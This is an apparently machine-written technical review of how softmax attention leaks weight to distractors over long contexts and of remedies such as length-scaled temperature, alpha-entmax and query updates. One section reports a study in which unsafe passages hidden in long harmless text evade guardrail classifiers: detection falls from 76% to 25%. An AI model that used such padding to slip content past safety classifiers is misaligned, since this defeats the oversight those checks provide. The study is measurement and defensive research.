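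Neutral text caused almost no loss in four of the five models. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, with a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median loss was at most 0.006 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. When competing statements replaced the neutral text in the same positions, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

The main analysis covers 126,473 trials with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It compares two predictors of the loss, each on its own. One is ln(1/a), where a is the attention weight on the relevant sentence, averaged over the eight chosen heads. The other is the logarithm of the prompt length.

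| Model | Trials | Variance explained by ln(1/a) | Variance explained by log length | Slope of loss on ln(1/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

If the probability of the right code were proportional to its attention weight, the slope would be 1. The steeper slopes mean that this probability falls faster than the weight on these heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until the weight falls to about 0.35, then rises steeply. Liu gives this threshold for that model only and expects it to differ in others.

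The figures for length are low partly because all these trials have 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so length varies only fourfold, while content varies from harmless to contradictory. A separate analysis from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, also a fourfold range, gives 32% against 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% against 3% for Llama-3.2-3B.

A larger problem is that the most harmful statements make the question unanswerable. If the prompt gives the river two codes in identical sentences, nothing indicates which is right, as with the decoys of Ghaffari and colleagues. A model that divided its probability equally among the correct code and k rivals would have a loss of ln(k + 1). The number of rivals is proportional to length and averages 50.5 at 32,768 tokens, which gives the following comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

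| Tokens | Rival codes, on average | Loss from an even guess | Measured median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 13 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 16K | 25 | 3.3 | 3.94 |
| 24K | 38 | 3.7 | 4.03 |
| 32K | 50.5 | 3.9 | 4.76 |

Guessing would therefore account for most of the loss. The rest could arise because the model prefers some codes to others, which raises the typical loss on a randomly chosen code. A larger β wouldn't help with this harmful tie.

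Statements about other nouns are a fairer test of leakage because the question remains answerable. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without a rival code, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 and accuracy was 97% to 100%. Attention on the relevant sentence explained 2% to 10% of the variance in these prompts. The strong correlation in the full data comes mainly from prompts with rival codes, where attention indicates which of several equally valid sentences the model is about to copy.

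The threshold may have the same source. In a short prompt, the relevant sentence gets between 51% and 77% of the attention, depending on the model. A single competing sentence with equal scores would take roughly half of that, so a weight near 0.35 could mark the point at which a competing sentence receives as much attention as the relevant one.

Liu states several further limits. The study changes the text but never the attention, so its results are predictive, not causal. It measures attention at a single position and doesn't correct for attention to the first token. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contains at least one rival code, so the effect of harmless lookalikes alone is unknown at those lengths. All the attention results come from one synthetic task.

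### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached the opposite conclusion about length. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler between them. In one test, they masked the filler so the model could attend only to the facts and the question, but the masked tokens still counted toward position numbers. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

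| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Masked keys get a weight of exactly zero, so leakage to the filler can't explain these losses. Attention to the visible keys may still have changed, because rotary position codes make scores depend on distance, and moving the facts 30,000 positions away can change their score gaps to every other visible key. Du and colleagues didn't measure attention, but they connect the losses with a bias towards positions that were common in training.

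Liu replies that a masked prompt is not a fair stand-in for a long one, since training never includes such jumps in position. Liu adds a control that Du and colleagues lacked, in which the same neutral text stays visible. On the code-finding task at 32,000 tokens, the visible text did no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right in 96% to 99% of trials, but masking the text lowered its accuracy to between 48% and 54%. The size of the effect depends on the model, and masking had little effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

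This reply is convincing for finding a fact but weaker for the reasoning tasks on which Du and colleagues based most of their case. Liu reproduced their masking result on MMLU, with losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but has no control with visible filler on that test beyond 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the text masked. Masked text again lowered the score more than visible text did, but the differences are small.

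Du and colleagues also ran tests without masking. With visible essays as filler, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers fell by 59 points within 7,000 tokens, while its accuracy at reciting the problem word for word fell by only 8. Jumps in position can't explain the 59-point loss, but leakage might. The recital result doesn't rule leakage out, because the recital was a separate run and doesn't show where the heads attended while the model was adding.

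In another test, they put blank space before the facts and kept the question right next to the facts, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. But blank space itself affects accuracy. In Liu's test at 4,096 tokens, it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score to 36.0%, while ordinary filler lowered it by less than two points.

Length alone seems to do little harm to retrieval in small models, up to 32,000 tokens. Its effect on reasoning is still an open question. Settling it would require testing models with visible neutral text at 30,000 tokens and recording their attention on the facts.

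### Guardrails and direct interventions

Chen, Wu and Hu measured attention in guardrails, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They hid an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and lengthened the combined text from about 250 to 32,000 words. Averaged over 15 guardrails, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76% to 25%. In six of the guardrails, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the passage, averaged over all heads and layers. It fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The lost weight went mainly to the surrounding text, since the share of the first token and the instructions also fell slightly in most models.

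A control experiment filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection still fell from 85% to 68%, a drop about a third as large as the original loss. This input has no harmless text for attention to leak to, so something else must cause that part of the loss. Possible causes include position codes beyond the trained range and the unusual input itself, which repeats one passage dozens of times.

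Filler on the same topic as the passage did about 2 to 4 points less harm than random filler. The result with hard distractors was the reverse, probably because the tasks differ. A similar passage with another fact misleads a model that has to name one fact, but more text about a dangerous subject may help a model that only has to detect that subject, since the leaked weight then falls on values that point towards the same answer.

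Across six models and eight lengths, attention on the passage correlated with detection at 0.56 after adjusting for length. This is weak evidence of causation, because the 48 points come from only six models and some third factor might raise both attention and detection in better guardrails.

Interventions give stronger evidence. Chen, Wu and Hu multiplied the attention on the unsafe passage by 2, 4 or 8 in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the answer.

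The effect is modest for such a large change. In LlamaGuard3-8B, one of the guardrails, the selected heads gave the passage an average of 9% of their attention at 32,000 words. Multiplying a weight of 9% by 8 and rescaling raises it to about 45%. Hiding all the surrounding text from the model raised detection by 22.5 points, from 47.8% to about 70%. Most of that gain must come through other heads, other query positions or earlier layers, where the surrounding text also changes the vectors that the selected heads read.

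Sharpening attention has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.9, which multiplies every gap by 1.11, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. Chen, Wu and Hu halved the temperature in only the 10% of heads that most favoured the target. At 32,000 words, this raised the guardrails' average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 40 to 56. The tasks and models also differed, so these results don't prove that the choice of heads explains the contrast. But a drop in accuracy after sharpening a whole network doesn't show that leakage was harmless, because the change also affects heads that need to spread their attention.

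## Choosing how sharp a head must be for a given length

A head that is sharp enough for 16 keys can leak most of its attention at 16,000. The sharpness it needs depends on the number of visible keys n, the largest leak ε that the next layer can tolerate, and the smallest score gap γ between the highest-scoring key and any other key before extra scaling.

### A rule for β

Multiplying the scores by β turns a gap of γ into βγ. By the logarithmic-margin lemma, the leak then stays below ε if

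β ≥ (ln(n − 1) − ln ε)/γ

This leaves out the lemma's factor of 1 − ε, which matters only for large leaks.

The idealised max-finding head leaks the most attention when every competitor is a copy of the number just below the maximum, at a gap of 1.236. The table gives the β needed in that case, calculated with the factor of 1 − ε included.

| Visible keys | β for a leak of one half | β for a leak of 1% | Leak if β stays at 5.9 |
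|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1% |
| 1,024 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 92% |

Keeping the leak at 1% with a thousand times as many keys requires only about twice the β, but a head that keeps its old β will leak far more. The rule is strict because it allows numbers in the list to repeat any number of times. If they all differ, the leak is at most exp(−1.236β), so a β of 3.7 holds it to about 1% at any length.

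Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested the rule with ε = ½ on the card game SET. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is the same on all three or different on all three. A layer with hand-set weights is given one card and scores every pair of cards on the table. A pair that completes a set scores 1.5 higher than the closest miss. For P pairs the rule gives β = ln(2P)/1.5, which is 2.7 for 8 cards and 7.9 for 364. The layer made errors from 48 cards upwards when β was fixed at its 8-card value, but when β was set by the rule, it made none up to 364 cards, in 1,200 deals per size.

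The rule must use the score gap at the sequence length in question. In the max-retrieval task of Veličković and colleagues, the gap between the top two priorities shrinks roughly like 1/n. If priorities are evenly spaced and scores rise linearly with priority at slope a, a 1% leak requires βa to be about 4.6n. Going from 16 to 4,096 items multiplies the required sharpness by 256, although ln n only triples.

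### Larger weights

Doubling every entry of a head's query matrix doubles all its scores, which has the same effect as a β of 2. Training sharpens heads in this way. In Veličković and colleagues' single-head model, despite a penalty on large weights, the spread between the highest and lowest scores grew during training, and so did its upper bound, which they compute from the weight matrices.

The bound also gives a minimum size for the weights. Keeping the leak to 1% requires a spread of at least 7.3 for 16 keys and 14.3 for 16,384. Layer normalisation just before the attention step fixes the lengths of the input vectors, so the query and key matrices have to produce the larger spread. The lower bound on the product of their largest singular values therefore roughly doubles.

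Larger weights need no extra computation, but they sharpen the head at every length, including short ones where it was already sharp enough. Veličković and colleagues also warn that larger weights encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the highest score.

### Multiplying scores by log length

A factor that depends on length leaves short inputs almost unchanged. For the max-finding head and a 1% leak, the rule is a straight line in the logarithm of the length:

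β = 3.72 + 0.81·ln(n − 1)

Scalable-Softmax (Nakanishi, 2025) also multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with ln n. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) writes this factor as δ + s·ln n and sets δ to 1. As with the similar factor of Gollapudi and colleagues, the leak at a fixed gap γ shrinks as the sequence gets longer only if sγ is above 1.

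Leaving out the constant term and scaling β in proportion to ln n makes the head sharper than necessary at long lengths. If the max-finding head's β is set this way to leak 1% at 16 keys, it rises to 20.7 at 16,384 keys, where 11.6 would keep the leakage at 1%.

The extra computation is negligible, but the effect on language models can be large. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then hid a passkey in 16,384 tokens of simple filler. The softmax model found it 0.8% of the time and the Scalable-Softmax model 75.2%. In a harder version with 8,192 tokens, the figures were 0% and 14.8%.

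The main drawback of a single schedule is that it also sharpens heads that should spread their attention. Vasylenko and colleagues trained another model with a separate multiplier for every head and position, and the heads learned very different schedules. A power of ln n fitted these multipliers best, but it explained only 17% of their variation. They report an R² of −14 for a plain logarithm, which is far worse than a constant. A least-squares fit with a free constant term can't do worse than a constant, so this figure probably comes from a restricted fit and is poor evidence against a logarithm. The evidence that heads differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

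### Adaptive temperature

Scalable-Softmax applies the same factor to a focused head and a dispersed one. The adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues depends on how dispersed the head is. It computes the attention weights once, measures their entropy H, and computes them again with

β = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

unless this is below 1, in which case β stays at 1. To fit the polynomial, they collected inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score and found the β that gave the right item the most weight on each.

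The correction is small. The polynomial never gives a β above about 2.4, and it falls below 1 at an entropy near 6, which corresponds to an even split among roughly 400 keys. A head with higher entropy gets no correction. Accuracy on max retrieval rose from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. These gains, averaged over ten training runs, are statistically significant but recover little of the loss.

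Adaptive temperature needs a second softmax calculation, and a single-head model can use it without retraining. It is harder to use in larger models, and adding it to Gemma 2B only at inference did not work on a benchmark of thirty algorithms written out as text. Veličković and colleagues explain that a number in the text often spans several tokens, so a head shouldn't concentrate on one of them. Gemma 2B fine-tuned with adaptive temperature in every head beat the ordinary fine-tuned model on nearly all thirty algorithms.

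### Exact zeros with α-entmax

α-entmax replaces the exponential in softmax with a threshold:

a_j = max(0, (α − 1)·s_j − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. The result approaches softmax as α approaches 1, and it is sparsemax at α = 2. A larger α produces more zeros.

A unique winner gets all the weight if every competitor has a gap of at least 1/(α − 1). If the winner's weight is 1, then (α − 1) times its score is 1 above the threshold τ, so (α − 1) times the score of any competitor at least 1/(α − 1) behind is at or below τ. The required gap doesn't depend on the number of keys. For k tied winners, Vasylenko and colleagues prove that a smaller gap, k^(−(α − 1))/(α − 1), is enough.

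Sparsemax would leak nothing at any length for the max-finding head, because the head's score gap of 1.236 exceeds the required gap of 1. Entmax with α = 1.5 requires a gap of 2, which the head reaches when its scores are multiplied by a β of about 1.6. Softmax needs a β of 11.6 to hold the leak to 1% at 16,384 keys.

α-entmax limits the leak even when the gap is too small to prevent it. A competitor gets weight only if its scaled score exceeds the threshold, and the winner's scaled score is at least (α − 1)γ higher. The winner's weight is therefore either 1 or more than ((α − 1)γ)^(1/(α − 1)). For α = 1.5 and a gap of 1.236, the winner gets at least 38% of the weight at any length. With the same gap, softmax with β = 1 can leave the winner with 0.02% at 16,384 keys.

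Finding the threshold τ takes a search or a specialised routine. A key with zero weight passes no gradient back through the head, and some tasks need more keys than the threshold lets through. On a task of looking up several two-token entries in 16,384 tokens, accuracy was 66.8% with plain α-entmax and 80.2% with softmax.

Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combine α-entmax with a multiplier of the form δ + b·(ln n)^c, where the model can compute b and c separately for each head and token. This method, ASEntmax, reached 99.0% on the same test. It also found the passkey in 97.4% of the 16,384-token texts, compared with 1.2% for α-entmax alone, so the exact zeros helped little there without the scaling. On a copying task, every head learned a negative c, which makes attention less sharp as the text grows.

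### Updating the queries for each input

Bansal and colleagues change the scores themselves. They run the model over the context once and store the keys and values. They then take 32 gradient steps on the query matrices, each on a random 128-token span of the context, and keep everything else fixed.

Their argument for why this helps starts from the negative logarithm of the target's attention weight. The gradient of this loss with respect to the query is

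(μ − k*)/√d

where k* is the target's key and μ is the average of all keys, weighted by attention. A small step against the gradient moves the query towards the target's key and away from the average, so the target's log-odds rise. But the model doesn't know which token is the target, so the method minimises ordinary next-token loss on the random stretches instead. The proof covers the actual method only to the extent that this loss pushes the queries the same way.

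Bansal and colleagues compared query updates with spending the same computation on written reasoning. In banking logs of 9,560 tokens, the relevant tokens received 0.25 of the attention with query updates and 0.04 with written reasoning, a difference equivalent to raising their scores by about 2.1. Accuracy was 8.4% with query updates and 1.0% with written reasoning. In logs of 512 tokens, written reasoning was more accurate, at 36% against 28% for query updates.

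The results are more encouraging on LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test on long texts where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Qwen3-8B averaged 32.3% with no extra computation, 42.3% with written reasoning and 48.8% with query updates. Qwen3-4B averaged 27.0%, 33.5% and 39.6% in the same three conditions.

The 32 steps take about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens, and they have to be repeated for every new context. The learning rate also has to be chosen carefully. Bansal and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset using held-out examples, and at the highest rate they tested, accuracy on the longest banking logs fell to zero.

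### Comparing items inside the layer

An ordinary head gives each item a score and has to rank items correctly even when their scores are almost equal. Mohsenvand's layer compares the items directly. For each item in a max-retrieval set, it counts the other items with a higher priority. This count is a whole number at any set size, and the layer puts all the weight on the item with the lowest count.

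A hard comparison has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats each comparison as a smooth S-shaped curve. The layer still computes its answer with exact zeros and ones.

Mohsenvand also trained networks that lack one or both parts of this design. The table gives their accuracy on sets of 4,096 items.

| How the network ranks items | Read as trained, with soft weights | Same network with all weight on the top item |
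|---|---|---|
| Learned score for each item | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Comparisons, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |

The soft count fails because small errors add up. Each soft comparison is slightly too high or too low, and the error differs between classes of item by about 0.001 to 0.003. Over 4,096 rivals, the counts can drift apart by 5 to 11, while the correct counts of the top two items differ by only 1. A hard test rounds every comparison to 0 or 1, so these errors don't accumulate.

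For 16,384 items, the layer compares about 268 million ordered pairs, while a single softmax query computes 16,384 scores. The general version of the layer, which handles relations between items, needs computation that grows with the cube of the number of items. The layer also receives the result of each priority comparison as an input, whereas a softmax network has to learn a score that orders the items. The layer is a good solution when the relevant quantity is available as a number, but the experiment doesn't show how to get such a number from ordinary text.

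### Max retrieval, method by method

All three groups trained on sets of at most 16 items with ten possible classes, so random guessing gives 10%.

| Method | Measured by | 16 items | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Veličković and colleagues | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 22.6% |
| Softmax, adaptive temperature | Veličković and colleagues | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 24.9% |
| Softmax | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.2% | 93.2% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
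| Softmax, very low fixed temperature | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.2% | 94.2% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scalable-Softmax | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.4% | 95.9% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Softmax over the top two keys | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.4% | 95.4% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| α-entmax, α = 1.5 | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.4% | 94.7% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| α-entmax, α = 16 | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.5% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
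| ASEntmax, exponent 3 | Vasylenko and colleagues | 99.6% | 98.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Comparisons inside the layer | Mohsenvand | ≥ 99.95% | ≥ 99.95% | ≥ 99.95% | ≥ 99.95% |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Veličković and colleagues report the average of ten training runs. Vasylenko and colleagues report the best model from three random seeds and several learning rates, chosen by accuracy on inputs eight times as long as those in training, and test it on 1,000 sets per size. Mohsenvand reports the lowest result from ten runs, each tested on 10,240 sets per size. Mohsenvand's own softmax networks scored up to 18.5 percentage points below the published softmax results, so some difference in the training set-ups affects accuracy. These differences could not account for the gap between 62.7% and 99.95%. The comparison layer's accuracy stays at or above 99.95% up to 16,384 items, and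 all its errors are on sets whose two highest priorities are equal as floating-point numbers.

Even when only the top two keys are kept, accuracy falls from 99.4% to 48.3%. Attention can't disperse over thousands of low-scoring keys in this case, so most of the loss must come from near-ties between the two keys or from the wrong key scoring highest.

The required sharpness in this task grows like n, which also explains why α-entmax falls. Its gap condition doesn't depend on n, but the gaps shrink below it as n grows. Raising ln n to a power helps, since (ln n)³ grows 27-fold between 16 and 4,096 items, while ln n grows only threefold. Fixing the ASEntmax exponent at 1, 2 and 3 gave 44.5%, 55.1% and 62.7% at 4,096 items, but an exponent of 4 gave only 45.9%.

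### How sharpening fails

If a wrong key has the highest score, a large β moves attention away from the right one. Suppose the right key scores 0.5 below one wrong key and 5 above a thousand others. Its weight is 11% at β = 1 and peaks at about 28% near β = 1.7, where the thousand others together get little weight. It then drops to 8% at β = 5 and 0.7% at β = 10. It stays below one half at every β, because the higher-scoring key always gets more.

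Once the true gaps between scores are smaller than the score errors, the errors decide which item wins. In Mohsenvand's softmax networks, scores rose correctly with priority within each class, but every class had its own small offset. Converted to units of priority, the offsets spanned 0.0019 to 0.0060 of the range. In a set of 16 items, the top two priorities differ by 0.059 on average, about ten times the largest of these figures, so training put little pressure on the network to remove the offsets. At 4,096 items they differ by only 0.00024, and the network often picks the item whose class has the higher offset. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy with hard attention to within about 0.5 percentage points. Hard attention was still more accurate than soft attention on these networks (36.3% against 17.6%), but no choice of β can correct a wrong ranking.

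Too much sharpness can also stop a head from learning. A weight's sensitivity to its own score, βa(1 − a), is almost zero when the weight a is close to 1. If the max-finding head trains on worst-case lists of 16 keys with the β of 11.6 that it would need for 16,384 keys, the top key's weight is over 500 times less responsive than with a β of 5.9. If a wrong key had the same lead, its weight would be just as hard to reduce. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the decline of α-entmax at high α, from 53.4% at α = 16 to 28.1% at α = 64, to this loss of gradient. A multiplier that grows with length reduces the problem because it keeps the head less sharp on the short inputs used in training.

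### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Running a head with all its weight on the top key helps show whether its errors come from leaked attention or from ranking the wrong key first. Mohsenvand tried this on six SET layers trained on tables of 8 cards. At 364 cards, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 99.8%, so the leak had caused almost all the errors. In the softmax networks for max retrieval, the same change left accuracy at 36.3%, so most of the remaining errors came from the ranking.

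- If the right key wins but many weak competitors supply most of S, raise β in that head according to the rule. Multiplying the scores of the SET layers by 2, 4 and 8 gave 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. A log-length multiplier suits inputs of varying length. α-entmax is an option for a model that has yet to be trained, if the head needs only a few keys.
- If a few near-ties supply most of S, first check whether their values differ enough to matter. If they do, a 99/1 split between two keys needs a β of 4.6 divided by their score difference, at any length. Exact zeros don't help much, since sparsemax still splits two keys that differ by 0.1 55/45. Sharpening is safe only if the difference is well above the head's score errors. Otherwise, train on closer items to widen the gap, or compare the items directly if the input supplies the relevant number.
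- If the wrong key wins, leave β alone until the ranking is fixed. Retraining on the failing inputs can fix it, and so can a direct comparison where one is available. For a long context that justifies the extra computation, query updates may change the ranking without retraining the whole model, but the learning rate has to be tuned for the task.
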